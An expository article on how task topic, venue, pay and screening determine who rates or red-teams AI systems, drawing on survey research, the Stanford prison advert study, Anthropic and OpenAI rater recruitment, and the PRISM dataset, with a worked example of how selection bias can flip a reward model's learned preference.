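# How task selection determines who gives feedback to AI systems

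## How a task's topic, place and format select its participants

Companies that build AI systems rely on people's judgements of how those systems behave. Some of these people are paid to compare a chatbot's answers or write prompts meant to make it fail. Others vote on public websites or press a thumbs-up button while using a product. Nearly all of them chose to take part, and many more people saw the same task or button and did not. When people decide for themselves whether to take part, which is called self-selection, participants differ from those who stayed away.

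The pool is the people who gave feedback. A developer usually wants their judgements to represent those of a larger target population, such as a product's users or a country's adults. Selection bias is the part of the difference between the pool's average judgement and the target population's that comes from who took part. What participants were given to judge and how they judged it can also affect the result. Any rater will give different feedback if they see only medical questions or if they hurry.

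In preference rating, a person reads a prompt and two or more responses to it, then picks the best one or scores each. Some comparisons have a right answer, as when one response gets a sum wrong. Others depend on taste or values, such as whether a chatbot should answer a question about drug doses or refuse. Two careful raters can disagree on such questions without either making a mistake, and the result then depends on which of them is in the rater pool.

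Developers can't pay people to judge every response a chatbot might give, so they use the ratings they have to train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the responses raters preferred. They then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. Some methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on raters' comparisons, but the raters' preferences shape the chatbot in much the same way. A preference common among a few hundred raters can therefore affect the responses that millions of users receive.

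Red-teaming means trying to make an AI system behave badly to find its faults. A red-teamer might pose as a worried parent to get a dangerous recipe, or switch languages halfway through a conversation. Red-teaming produces a list of failures rather than an average opinion, so the selection of participants affects which failures are found. If nobody in the group speaks Swahili, the group will miss faults that appear only in Swahili.

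### Three features of a task, and two kinds of selection

A task's topic can attract people, as a discussion of religion might attract the devout and the firmly atheist. It can also repel them, as when crowdworkers decline to read offensive content.

Place covers country, language and venue (the website, classroom or conference where people find the task). Most people in the world will never see a request in English on an American crowdwork site, and many of those who could find it would struggle to read it.

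A task's format is how the work runs, including its length, pay and interface, and whether people have to apply first. An unpaid hour at a desktop computer suits different people than five paid minutes on a phone.

Screening is a separate process in which the organiser decides who may take part, by test, quota, country or application. It usually happens after people have decided whether to apply, and can only choose among those who did. An organiser who sets a quota of fifty women and fifty men fixes the number of each, but not which women and men apply. The organiser can look up the screening rules and can usually count the people rejected under them, but has no record of people who read the invitation and moved on.

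### Leverage-salience theory

Survey researchers have studied how people decide whether to take part for decades, because refusals can make survey estimates less accurate. *Leverage-Saliency Theory of Survey Participation* (Groves, Singer and Corning, 2000) proposes that the same feature of a request affects people differently, and affects their decision only if the request brings it to their attention. *Beyond Response Rates* (Medway, 2012), a dissertation on paying survey respondents, separates the idea into three parts: leverage is how much a feature matters to the person, valence is whether the person counts it for or against taking part, and salience is how prominent the request makes it.

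How an invitation presents a task can change who takes part, even if the task stays the same. For example, an invitation might offer £10 for rating a chatbot's medical answers. A nurse may accept because of the subject, and a student because of the money. A third person, who distrusts AI companies, sees the developer's name and deletes the message. If the fee were in the subject line and the developer's name in the small print, the nurse would probably make the same decision, more students would join, and the third person might join too.

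Pay should matter most to people who have no other reason to take part. Groves and colleagues tested this in a postal follow-up to a survey of Detroit residents, sending some of them $5 in advance. Medway reports that the money raised response more among residents who had reported little community involvement than among active residents, who tended to reply anyway.

Four years later, Groves, Presser and Dipko (2004) ran a fuller test in *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions*, crossing five survey topics with five populations and two levels of incentive. They chose populations with known attributes that bore on the topics, so they could predict who was likely to care about which survey. They expected people interested in a topic to cooperate more than others, money to narrow that gap, and the gap to distort the survey's key statistics.

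The first expectation held for most of the groups. In *The Presentation of a Web Survey, Nonresponse and Measurement Error*, Tourangeau, Groves and colleagues (2009) report that the topic had large effects on response in three of the populations and none in a fourth, contributors to fringe political candidates. The evidence that cash brings in less interested people is weaker. Medway considered this experiment together with a later series by Groves and others (2006) and found only mixed support.

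The clearest example in the 2006 series is a questionnaire that researchers mailed to members of the American Birding Association, contributors to the World Wildlife Fund and members of the general public. They told some people that the survey was about birds and bird-watching, and others that it was about the design of indoor shopping malls. The birders returned the bird version at much higher rates than the other two groups did. Among the wildlife contributors, those who returned the bird version were much more likely to say they had watched birds in the past year than those who returned the mall version. An estimate of how common bird-watching is among these contributors would therefore have depended on which version they were sent. A $2 payment in the envelope weakened the link between topic and participation.

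The cover of the bird version may explain some of that difference. Tourangeau and colleagues point out that it had a large picture of a bird, which could have prompted memories of bird-watching in people who would have replied anyway. They also note that this was the only one of three attempts in the 2006 series that changed response rates.

Payment does not always attract people who are uninterested in the topic. Medway cites an American telephone survey on health information, run for the National Cancer Institute, in which the promise of cash raised the proportion of respondents who had had cancer. In another experiment, which Medway co-authored, $5 in advance brought more people who did no voluntary work into a postal survey, but the same sum had no such effect in a telephone survey. Payment can therefore change who takes part, but an organiser cannot rely on it to attract a particular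 kind of person.

### Two adverts that differ in three words

In *Let's Go Directly to Jail!*, a manuscript later published as *Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment* (2007), Carnahan and McFarland tested how much a few words in an invitation change the kind of person who answers it. The words came from a 1971 advertisement by the psychologists Craig Haney, Curtis Banks and Philip Zimbardo, who sought male students for "a psychological study of prison life". From the 75 who responded, they picked the 24 they judged most stable and mature and randomly assigned them to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison. They stopped the planned two-week study after six days because the guards were abusing the prisoners. Textbooks often cite the study as proof that a powerful situation can make normal young men cruel.

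Carnahan and McFarland asked whether the young men who answered the 1971 advert for the Stanford prison experiment were normal. They placed two adverts in student newspapers at universities in Kentucky and Tennessee, both offering $70 a day for one to two weeks, roughly the original $15 adjusted for inflation. One repeated the 1971 wording, and the other left out the phrase "of prison life". All applicants filled in a background form and seven personality scales.

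The plain advert brought in 61 usable applications within two weeks. The prison advert took six weeks to bring in 30, and got there only after the researchers had also run it at two of the universities that had carried the plain one. So the three words seem to have put many people off. Those who did apply also had different personalities:

| Trait (average answer, scale of 1 to 5) | "Study of prison life" (30 men) | "Study" (61 men) | Approximate standardised difference |
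|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 3.20 | 2.52 | +0.9 |
| Social dominance | 2.57 | 2.04 | +0.7 |
| Narcissism | 3.67 | 3.29 | +0.7 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.99 | 2.71 | +0.6 |
| Authoritarianism | 2.67 | 2.41 | +0.4 |
| Empathy | 3.39 | 3.63 | −0.4 |
| Altruism | 2.45 | 2.57 | −0.4 |

The last column roughly converts the t-values that Carnahan and McFarland report into units of one standard deviation. Conventionally, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so the difference in aggression is large for an edit of three words. The results in the bottom three rows are less certain. They are significant only because the researchers had predicted the direction of the differences and used one-tailed tests; all three would narrowly miss significance on two-tailed tests. The researchers also assigned the adverts to universities rather than to individual students, so differences between campuses could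 explain some of the results. However, the prison volunteers from the two universities that ran both adverts did not differ on any scale from the other prison volunteers.

The $70 payment may well have also drawn nearly half of the prison volunteers. When Carnahan and McFarland used the seven scores to guess which advert each man had answered, they were right about 57 of the 61 plain-advert volunteers but only 16 of the 30 prison volunteers. The other 14 had the profile of someone who would have answered either advert.

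The differences in the table could also have arisen because men applying for the prison study made themselves sound tough on the questionnaire. To check this, Carnahan and McFarland asked other students to fill in the same scales while imagining that they were applying, some to the prison study and some to the plain one. The two groups did not differ on any of the seven traits. This favours the simpler explanation, that different people applied, although the test was a weak one because the imaginary applicants had nothing at stake and most of them were women.

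Haney and Zimbardo objected in 2009 that the paper was an example of "persistent dispositionalism", psychologists' habit of explaining harmful behaviour by individual traits when the evidence points to the circumstances. The 1971 team had also argued from the start that chance alone decided who became a guard, and that personality scores did not predict how men behaved as guards or prisoners.

Random assignment makes the guards comparable with the prisoners, but it cannot make the 24 men representative of everyone who read the advert, including those who did not apply. McFarland and Carnahan (2009) made a similar point in their reply, *A situation's first powers are attracting volunteers and selecting participants*. They said they appreciated the original experiment, but that as a model of the power of situations it took too little account of self-selection and selection by others, both of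 which depend partly on personality.

Screening, or selection by others, may not have undone the advert's effect on who took part. Carnahan and McFarland excluded 48 applicants for reasons such as a criminal record, a history of mental illness or repeated fighting, and the table shows the differences that remained. They also calculated from the published figures that the 24 men chosen in 1971 averaged about 4.57 on an old scale of authoritarianism. The average was 3.78 across 2,099 people when psychologists developed that scale, and a sample of inmates at San Quentin prison had scored 4.73.

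This does not settle the dispute over why the guards turned cruel, which concerns what happened after the volunteers arrived. Carnahan and McFarland ran no mock prison, and they say they cannot know how their volunteers would have behaved in one. The narrower claim, that the wording changed who volunteered, is the one that applies to a call for red-teamers or raters.

### When the stated topic makes no difference

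Keusch's *The role of topic interest and topic salience* cites a German study in which 92% of 2,000 respondents called an interesting topic an important or very important reason to take part in a survey. Actual participation is less consistently tied to the topic.

Tourangeau and colleagues studied 3,000 members of two commercial web panels, whose members sign up to receive surveys by email. All 3,000 had just completed a survey on "attitudes and lifestyles", which included questions about guns, the issues they thought important and how far they trusted various organisations. A month later, the researchers invited them to a second, seemingly unrelated survey, varying its stated topic (crime prevention or gun control policies), stated sponsor (a coalition of gun owners, a coalition for victims of gun violence, or a neutral research centre) and stated length.

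The topic barely affected the response rate, with 67.8% completing the crime prevention survey and 67.0% the gun control survey. Response rates for the three sponsors ranged from 66.0% to 68.2%. Members who had rated the assigned topic as important were no more likely to respond than other members, and sponsorship by the gun owners' coalition did not draw in opponents of gun control. Expected length had a small effect, as 69.9% of those who expected the survey to take five minutes finished it, compared with 65.4% of those who expected twenty.

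The venue mattered far more. With other factors held constant, the odds of replying were 1.7 times as high for members of one panel as for members of the other. The researchers suspect that pay explains the difference, since the more responsive panel credited its members with $3.50 for each survey, while the other entered them in a sweepstake.

Under leverage-salience theory, differences between the settings could explain why this result seems to contradict the bird-watching one. Panel members have already agreed to answer surveys on any topic. Those in the first panel received a median of 1.5 requests a week, and Tourangeau and colleagues suggest that people in that position stop noticing the details. The invitations also came from the panel company rather than the supposed sponsor, which made the sponsor less prominent. The two topics, crime prevention and gun control, were much more alike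 than birds and shopping malls. Much of the selection had also happened earlier, since only 4.1% of the invited members of one panel and 14.8% of the other had completed the first survey.

The wording did change some of the answers, though. Among members who believed that the gun owners' coalition was the sponsor, those who liked it most were the most likely to have moved their answers in a pro-gun direction since the first survey. They seem to have been helping an organisation they approved of. The task's presentation changed how people judged without changing who took part, the reverse of what happened with the prison advert. Nobody could have told these two effects apart from the final answers alone.

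Outside panels, the topic again affects response, even online. Marcus, Bosnjak and colleagues (2007), in *Compensating for low topic interest and long surveys*, emailed 2,152 people who ran personal websites in German. Of those asked about the motives and personality of website owners, 30.3% completed the survey, compared with 19.0% of those asked about psychological aspects of internet use in general. Length had a similar effect, with 30.8% completing a version that took 10 to 20 minutes and 18.6% completing one that took 30 to 60. A lottery for two bookshop vouchers made no overall difference. An offer of personal feedback on the results helped only with the less interesting topic, where it raised response from 16.7% to 23.5%. This is consistent with leverage-salience theory, in which one attractive feature can make up for the lack of another.

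A reasonable guess from these two studies is that a task's stated topic affects which occasional volunteers take part much more than it affects which daily participants do, and that the important selection of daily participants happened when they joined the platform.

### How participation turns into bias

Whether any of this distorts feedback depends on a relation that survey statisticians can write in one line. Give every person in the target population a participation probability p, the chance that this person takes part in this task, and a judgement y, for example 1 for preferring response A and 0 for preferring response B. People with a high p turn up in the pool more often, so in a pool of reasonable size the average judgement comes close to

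mean of (p × y) ÷ mean of p.

The covariance of p and y is by definition the mean of (p × y) minus the product of the two means. Subtract the population's true average, the mean of y, from the pool's average, and what remains is

**selection bias = covariance of p and y ÷ mean of p.**

The covariance is positive when people who lean towards A are more likely to join, negative when they are less likely to, and zero when leaning towards A is unrelated to joining.

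A hypothetical example shows how much participant selection can affect feedback. Suppose a developer wants to know whether people prefer a direct answer or a refusal to a borderline question. Half of the target population are enthusiastic about the technology, and 65% of them prefer the direct answer. The other half are cautious, and 30% of them prefer the direct answer. The rating task appeals more to the enthusiasts.

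| | Share of population | Prefer the direct answer | Join the task | Share of pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 50% | 65% | 10% | 71% |
| Cautious | 50% | 30% | 4% | 29% |
| Everyone | 100% | 47.5% | 7% | 100% |

In the population, 47.5% prefer the direct answer, so a narrow majority prefers refusal. In the pool, the share who prefer the direct answer is (0.10 × 65% + 0.04 × 30%) ÷ 0.14 = 55%. The formula gives the same gap of 7.5 percentage points. The mean of p × y is 0.0385 and the product of the means is 0.07 × 0.475 = 0.03325. Dividing the difference, 0.00525, by 0.07 gives 0.075.

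A reward model does not store percentages. Developers usually turn preferences into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula in which the share of people who prefer A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

share preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Solving for the score difference gives the natural logarithm of the share preferring A divided by the share preferring B. With the whole population's judgements, the difference is ln(0.475 ÷ 0.525), so the direct answer scores about 0.10 below the refusal. With the pool's judgements, it is ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), so the direct answer scores about 0.20 above. The learned preference has reversed, even though no rater in the example was careless or dishonest. A chatbot trained to raise its score will now tend to give the direct answer, although most of the target population preferred the refusal.

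Inviting more people would not remove the bias. If the developer invited a thousand times as many, the pool would still be 71% enthusiasts and its figure would still be 55%, only with a smaller margin of error. Low turnout in itself is not the cause either. If the two groups had joined at 1% and 0.4%, the covariance and the mean would both have been a tenth as large, and the bias would still have been 7.5 points. The bias depends on the ratio between the groups' participation rates, and a ratio smaller than ten to four can still change the result. With these preferences, the pool favors the direct answer once enthusiasts are more than a third likelier to join than the cautious. In the website study, the more relevant topic raised participation by more than half. A topic that raised enthusiasts' participation that much here, without affecting the cautious, would be enough to reverse the overall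 preference.

Self-selection doesn't bias the average when joining is unrelated to the judgement. If both groups had joined at 7%, the pool would have come out at 47.5%. It would also have come out at 47.5% if they had joined at 10% and 4% but held the same views on refusals. The web panels resembled this second case. Half of the people who completed the first survey had a college degree, against a quarter of American adults. Yet 34% of them reported a gun in the household, the same share as in the General Social Survey, a national survey with a response rate of about 70%. Joining those panels had little to do with owning a gun. The same 3,000 people would have given a poor estimate of anything on which graduates and non-graduates disagree, unless their answers were reweighted by education.

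## Paid raters who choose or decline tasks

Many paid raters, like members of web panels, work through a standing marketplace. But they can usually see what a task involves and pays before accepting it, and they can abandon it partway through. The final pool therefore depends on who is eligible, who accepts, who passes any test and who keeps going. The organiser may then discard some of their answers.

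Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, described these steps in unusual detail for one of its early assistants. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked workers to chat with a language model that offered two replies at each turn. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for help with anything they liked and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the red-teaming task, they picked the more harmful reply, which the researchers treated as the worse one in training.

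### Who was eligible for Anthropic's task

Anthropic recruited raters mainly on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for short online jobs. It invited only workers in the United States who held the site's "Masters" qualification, which Amazon awarded for a record of successful work. The researchers had also tried the general and international workforce, but thought the quality of their work was considerably lower, based on spot checks rather than a systematic study.

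The Masters rule probably excluded newcomers as well as poor workers. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023) surveyed American Mechanical Turk workers, who reported that Amazon had stopped issuing the qualification in 2019. If so, nobody who joined later could have taken Anthropic's task, however good their work. Of the respondents, 55.9% called the Masters requirement unreasonable, more than objected to any other filter.

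Anthropic's researchers selected workers by their writing, which was easier to check than their judgment, and guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also be good judges. They did not test whether workers agreed with them about which replies were better. They looked at the roughly 20 workers who had produced about 80% of the data so far, and kept those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated. They would not have considered a thoughtful worker who had completed only a few conversations. They also hired freelancers through Upwork after similar light vetting.

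### Different workers for different data

This produced a group of around 30 "select" workers, about half from each site, who regularly received high-priority tasks. A wider group of Mechanical Turk workers received mainly red-teaming tasks, on a less regular schedule. Both groups filled in an anonymous demographic survey:

| | Wider group (115 people) | Select group (28 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52% | 46% |
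| Under 35 | 25% | 46% |
| 45 or older | 39% | 11% |
| White | 82% | 68% |
| High school or some college only | 35% | 18% |

The select workers were younger and more often had a degree. Each of them shifts the group's percentages by almost four points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The answers may also be unreliable. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 52% of workers said that questions about age lead them to answer untruthfully, and 41.5% said the same of questions about gender. Anonymity may have made Anthropic's workers more candid.

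None of the 115 people in the wider group was under 25, which is roughly what one would expect if Amazon had stopped issuing the Masters qualification a few years earlier.

How Anthropic paid raters affected how much each one contributed. Upwork freelancers could earn by the hour, while Mechanical Turk workers earned by the task. Bai and colleagues say that the Mechanical Turk workers tended to take on more work and that payment by the task encouraged quicker conversations. The select group was split about evenly between the two platforms, but its Mechanical Turk workers usually supplied 80–85% of its comparisons in a given week. The average Mechanical Turk worker in the group therefore supplied about four to six times as many comparisons as the average Upwork freelancer.

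The balance between the two tasks also changed as the project went on:

| Stage of data collection | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Model showing the best of several draft replies | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models retrained about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |
| Total | 118,000 | 44,000 |

The wider group did mainly red-teaming, so it probably had most of its influence on the harmlessness data from the first stage. The select workers would have had more say over what counted as helpful, especially later on.

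It is hard to know whether this division of labour changed what the reward models learned. Reward models trained mainly on one kind of data did much worse than chance at judging the other, but the instructions could explain that even if the workers did not differ. In one task, a reply was better if it gave people what they asked for, while in the other, such a reply was often the harmful choice. To isolate the effect of who took part, Anthropic would have had to give both groups the same conversations to judge.

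Workers could also leave the red-teaming task. Anthropic warned them about upsetting content and frequently invited them to switch to the helpfulness task, so those who continued were partly self-selected. Anthropic's separate 2022 red-teaming study covers that work in more detail.

### Why workers turn tasks down

When Huang and colleagues asked workers which kinds of question make them decide not to complete a task, 23.7% named offensive content and 19.1% named questions about mental health. Both subjects come up often when developers collect ratings of harmful responses. A task about self-harm might therefore lose some of the people with the most relevant experience.

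But the mental health figure may overstate this problem. Huang and colleagues quote a worker who avoids candid answers about their own mental health because requesters, the people who post tasks, have been known to ask the police to check on respondents. Someone with that worry might still be willing to judge a chatbot's advice to a stranger.

Some workers who dislike a subject do the task anyway but give bad answers. In total, 20.4% said they answer questions on offensive content untruthfully, and 18.4% said the same about questions on mental health. This affects the answers people give rather than who takes part, so recruiting a more representative pool would not fix it.

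A content warning lets people decline a task before they start. Under leverage-salience theory, the warning should matter most to people who feel strongly about the subject it names. Of the workers, 43.4% preferred a general warning and 30.9% preferred specific ones, such as "homophobia". Warnings protect workers, but they also make self-selection harder to measure, because some people who would have abandoned the task halfway now decline at the start and leave no record.

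Pay also affects who takes a task. The lowest hourly rate workers said they would accept for a task averaged $13.72, with a median of $12. Paying far more can make workers hurry to finish as many tasks as they can before others take them. Fast workers then supply more of the data, and careful ones may feel they have to speed up.

These answers came from the first people to respond to a $2.50 survey on Mechanical Turk, so they are weak evidence about people who skip surveys or rarely visit the site. Huang and colleagues also discarded 59 of the 207 responses as spam or incomplete. The percentages are self-reported and may differ from how often workers actually abandon tasks.

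### Screening for agreement

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, chose its raters quite differently for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow written instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues describe hiring about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. They assessed applicants in four ways:

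- how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings;
- how often they agreed with the researchers' rankings of model responses;
- how well they answered sensitive prompts themselves, as scored by the researchers;
- which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech about.

To pass, applicants needed roughly 75% agreement on each of the first two tests and six out of seven on the writing test. The last question was partly a substitute for demographic quotas, since OpenAI could not legally hire contractors by demographic group. The process favoured people who shared the researchers' sense of what was sensitive and what made a good response. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study".

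Nineteen of the contractors answered a voluntary survey. About three-quarters were under 35, and 17 of the 19 had a degree. The largest nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. Anthropic was recruiting mainly in the United States, so the two companies were relying on different groups of people to judge which responses were helpful.

Other developers have used similar criteria. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) says that raters are supposed to be well educated and have excellent English, and *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes keeping only those who agree closely with experts.

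An agreement test can catch careless applicants, but it can also reject careful ones who hold different values. Suppose equal numbers of the enthusiasts and cautious people from the earlier example apply for a rating job. The test has 20 comparisons and a pass mark of 15. Twelve have an obvious answer, which everyone gets right. The other eight are borderline questions on which the researchers preferred the direct answer to a refusal. To pass, an applicant must agree with the researchers on at least three of these eight.

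If each enthusiast prefers the direct answer 65% of the time and each cautious person 30% of the time, the binomial formula gives pass rates of about 97% and 45%. Enthusiasts make up more than two-thirds of those hired. On a new borderline question, the hired raters choose the direct answer 54% of the time, compared with 47.5% for all applicants, so the test has reversed the majority view even though everyone answered carefully.

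To check whether its screened raters were unusual, OpenAI hired a second group from the same suppliers without screening them, and used none of their ratings in training. The unscreened raters also strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, the older model OpenAI had built it from. They agreed with one another about 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened raters.

This suggests that screening did not create the preference for InstructGPT. It is less informative about contested questions, where raters may be more evenly split. Raters preferred the biggest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, so it would still have won if differences in raters' values had shifted that figure by several points. The second group had also chosen to work for the same suppliers, so comparing the two groups cannot reveal any bias from that choice.

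Whether it makes sense to screen raters for agreement depends on their role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters may apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider, provide evidence about facts or the community's views, or have some authority to decide because they represent the public. In the first role, a rater who keeps disagreeing with the designers is doing the job badly. But if the aim is to learn what the community thinks, rejecting that rater excludes some of the views the raters were hired to provide.

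Coyne puts OpenAI's method in the first category. Anthropic's is closer to gathering evidence, because the company mostly let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Anthropic kept the workers even though they agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time. But the researchers discussed difficult cases with the select workers on Slack, and Coyne argues that this made the workers' judgement less independent.

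Anthropic also found that when workers reviewed one another's conversations, those who often discussed difficult topics tended to have lower agreement scores, because the better reply was harder to identify. If Anthropic had dismissed low scorers, it would have lost some of the people who brought up the hardest subjects.

### Skipped and discarded answers

People who pass the screening can still be missing from parts of the data. OpenAI generally told its contractors to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, so the group of raters could change from one prompt to the next. Anthropic left out comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest available preference, so workers who often saw little difference between two replies had less influence than those with strong preferences.

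In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate how offensive social media comments were. Each person was given 40 comments and could answer "I do not understand this message", a kind of answer that researchers often throw away. Women chose that option for 5% of comments on average and men for 3%. People aged 50 or over chose it slightly more often than younger people.

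The regional differences were larger. The average was 6% in North America, Western Europe and Oceania, and 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and in the region covering China and its neighbours. This is surprising, because the comments were in English. Perhaps people whose first language was not English were reluctant to admit confusion after reporting good English to qualify for the study, but the figures cannot confirm that.

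Davani and colleagues removed these answers before the rest of their analysis, as many projects do. The effect on an overall average is probably small. If two equally large groups skip 6% and 2% of items, the second group gives 51% of the remaining answers. Even if their views differed by 35 percentage points, as in the example of the enthusiasts and the cautious, the average would move by less than half a point. Removing them could matter more for individual comments, such as one containing slang that most people in one group don't recognise.

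### Choosing from a long list of tasks

Some platforms let contributors pick from many tasks. *Cognitive Bias and Reassignment* (Gao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese-language platform the team ran, which offered over 200 tasks and attracted more than 10,000 people in six months. Contributors chose a task, wrote a question and compared answers from three randomly selected models. They picked the best answer, or wrote their own if none was good enough. Reviewers then checked each entry, and contributors received a reward if it was accepted.

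The analysis covers a much smaller group of 371 people who had each submitted at least 30 entries, across 43 types of task. It leaves out anyone who gave up after a few entries were rejected, so the results describe persistent contributors.

The people with the highest acceptance rates surprised Gao and colleagues. The median rate was about 70% for people whose education ended at high school and about 45% for those with a bachelor's degree. By age, the median was highest for people aged 30 to 39, at nearly 75%, and lowest for those aged 18 to 29. Women averaged 55% and men 45%. The researchers suggest that an intuitive understanding of a task may matter more than formal education.

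These comparisons don't separate ability from task choice. If people without degrees picked easier tasks, they could have had more entries accepted without being better at any particular task. A fairer test would compare the groups on the same tasks, or assign tasks at random.

Gao and colleagues also found that people often avoided tasks they did well and kept choosing ones they did badly. People with doctorates made up about 82% of the participants in a task called "weak correlation reasoning", far above their average participation of 14.4%. Reviewers accepted 42.9% of their entries there, compared with 50.8% overall. The researchers attribute such mismatches to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill in something to overestimate their ability.

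The evidence does not fully support that explanation, because people can choose a task often without thinking they are good at it. They may have found the reasoning task interesting or wanted a challenge. Rewards also varied with the difficulty and originality of an entry, so a contributor could sensibly prefer a task with a lower acceptance rate.

To improve the matching, the researchers trained a small language model to predict which groups would succeed at which tasks. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 61%, a relative gain of 35.78%. This gain was measured on past records, although the researchers describe it in their introduction as a rise in contributors' pass rate. They list a live trial as future work. If a platform assigned tasks this way, its reviewers' standards would help determine who took part as well as which entries counted.

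The order of the list can also matter. For *Hotter and Colder*, Friðriksdóttir, Nielsen and Einarsson (2025) recruited 170 volunteers to label Icelandic blog comments for 25 tasks, mostly through Facebook adverts about detecting hate speech and toxic behaviour. The volunteers labelled 877 comments for hate speech and 981 for toxicity, compared with an average of 522 per task. The researchers think the adverts probably contributed to these higher counts.

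Tasks later in the list received fewer labels, though, which makes the effect of the adverts uncertain. The most popular task was judging whether a comment was positive, negative or neutral, which had no special connection to the adverts. Friðriksdóttir and colleagues recommend showing each person the tasks in random order, which would help separate interest in a topic from fatigue. The volunteers' only reward was a prize draw, so paid raters might have worked further down the list.

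### Specialists, national pools and AI-generated ratings

Developers can also recruit specialists, such as doctors or programmers, to rate responses in their own field. Gao and colleagues still recommend this for specialised subjects, even though contributors without degrees did well. But on their platform, where most tasks were general, people with a medical background had a median acceptance rate of only about 30%.

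Specialists are most useful when a question has a right answer, such as whether a chatbot has given the correct dose of a drug. Patients and parents may reasonably disagree with doctors about whether the chatbot should give the dose at all. Coyne recommends separating these two kinds of question and choosing different raters for each.

Restricting a pool to one country involves a similar trade-off. The raters may know the local language and customs, but their views may not represent users elsewhere. International recruitment also has limits. Davani and colleagues aimed for at least 100 people in every country but fell short in South Korea and Qatar. They also accepted only people who said they read and wrote English well, which excludes a much larger share of the population in some countries than in others.

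AI models now do some of the rating. According to Coyne's assessment of the field, which is not a count of the ratings companies use, training on human feedback is still the dominant approach in 2026 and AI feedback is a major new trend. Using a model to compare responses is much cheaper than paying people, and early studies found that it worked about as well as human feedback on benchmarks, or better.

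People still influence AI-generated ratings. In constitutional AI, for example, a model judges responses against written principles, so it matters less who the raters are and more who writes the principles. The developer's staff usually write them, though some projects have asked a group of outsiders chosen to represent the public.

Conversely, some supposedly human work comes from AI. Huang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Veselovsky and colleagues, which estimated that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model to complete a summarising task. The share may differ when the task is only to choose between two responses. But if raters do use AI this way, even a carefully selected pool can submit a model's judgements instead of their own.

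## The PRISM study, where participants chose what to discuss

Contributors to Gao and colleagues' platform picked tasks from a list. In late 2023, a team led from the University of Oxford allowed much more freedom, paying 1,500 people to talk to chatbots about subjects they chose themselves. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) presents the conversations and scores with a detailed profile of each participant. These data can show whether different people bring up different subjects, and whether that changes which chatbot they seem to prefer.

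Self-selection happened twice in PRISM. People first decided whether to join, and those who joined then decided what to ask, which largely determined the answers they judged.

### Six conversations each

Participants began with a survey about their background, their values and what they wanted from a chatbot. The researchers then asked them to hold six conversations, two of each type:

- unguided, about anything at all;
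- values, about something important to them, such as work, religion, family or politics;
- controversy, about something on which people in their community, culture or country would disagree.

Within each type, the participant chose the subject and the wording. Up to four models, picked at random from 21, replied to the opening message. The participant scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which the participant didn't see. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model for at least one more turn. The models included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, which newer models have since overtaken. Kirk and colleagues gave no guidance on what made a reply good, because they wanted participants' own opinions.

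Participants held 8,011 conversations and scored 68,371 replies between 22 November and 22 December 2023. The whole task took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour. Of the 1,500 participants, 104 completed the survey but held no conversations, so 1,396 people judged the models.

### Who took part

All participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. They had to speak fluent English, use a laptop or desktop computer, and live in the country where they were born, although 12% turned out not to meet the last condition.

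The researchers used stratified samples for the United States and the United Kingdom, which Prolific matched to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. They planned for 300 people in each but ended up with 386 Americans and 341 Britons, because cyberattacks interrupted some participants, who came back to finish after Prolific had filled their places. Even after the researchers rebalanced the samples, the British one had too few people over 65 and the American one had too many white people. Rebalancing could not make up for groups with no participants, such as Asian women aged 45 to 54.

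The researchers ran 31 further recruitment drives, nearly all of them limited to a single country, and set quotas so that the countries with the most Prolific workers would not dominate. As a result, the chance that an eligible person took part varied enormously:

| Country | Eligible people on Prolific | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 36,205 | 386 | 1% |
| United Kingdom | 33,678 | 341 | 1% |
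| South Africa | 6,584 | 88 | 1% |
| Portugal | 3,284 | 7 | 0.2% |
| New Zealand | 389 | 77 | 20% |
| Israel | 272 | 61 | 22% |

Every eligible worker in Africa lived in South Africa, so the quotas could not spread the African places across several countries. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), a later analysis of the PRISM data, calls the sample more representative than those of many similar studies but "far from enough". The participants were born in 75 countries, yet 65% were white and 59% had a degree. About 84% had already used a language model, either directly or inside another product.

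### Who raised which topics

To find out what people had discussed, Kirk and colleagues used software to group similar opening messages. It sorted about 70% of them into 22 topics and left the rest unsorted.

The type of conversation strongly affected what people discussed. Controversy conversations were more often about abortion, gender identity or the Israel–Palestine conflict, while values conversations were more often about relationships, job hunting or religion. In unguided conversations, people were more likely to ask for recipes or travel tips. Climate change was the only topic with no significant link to conversation type.

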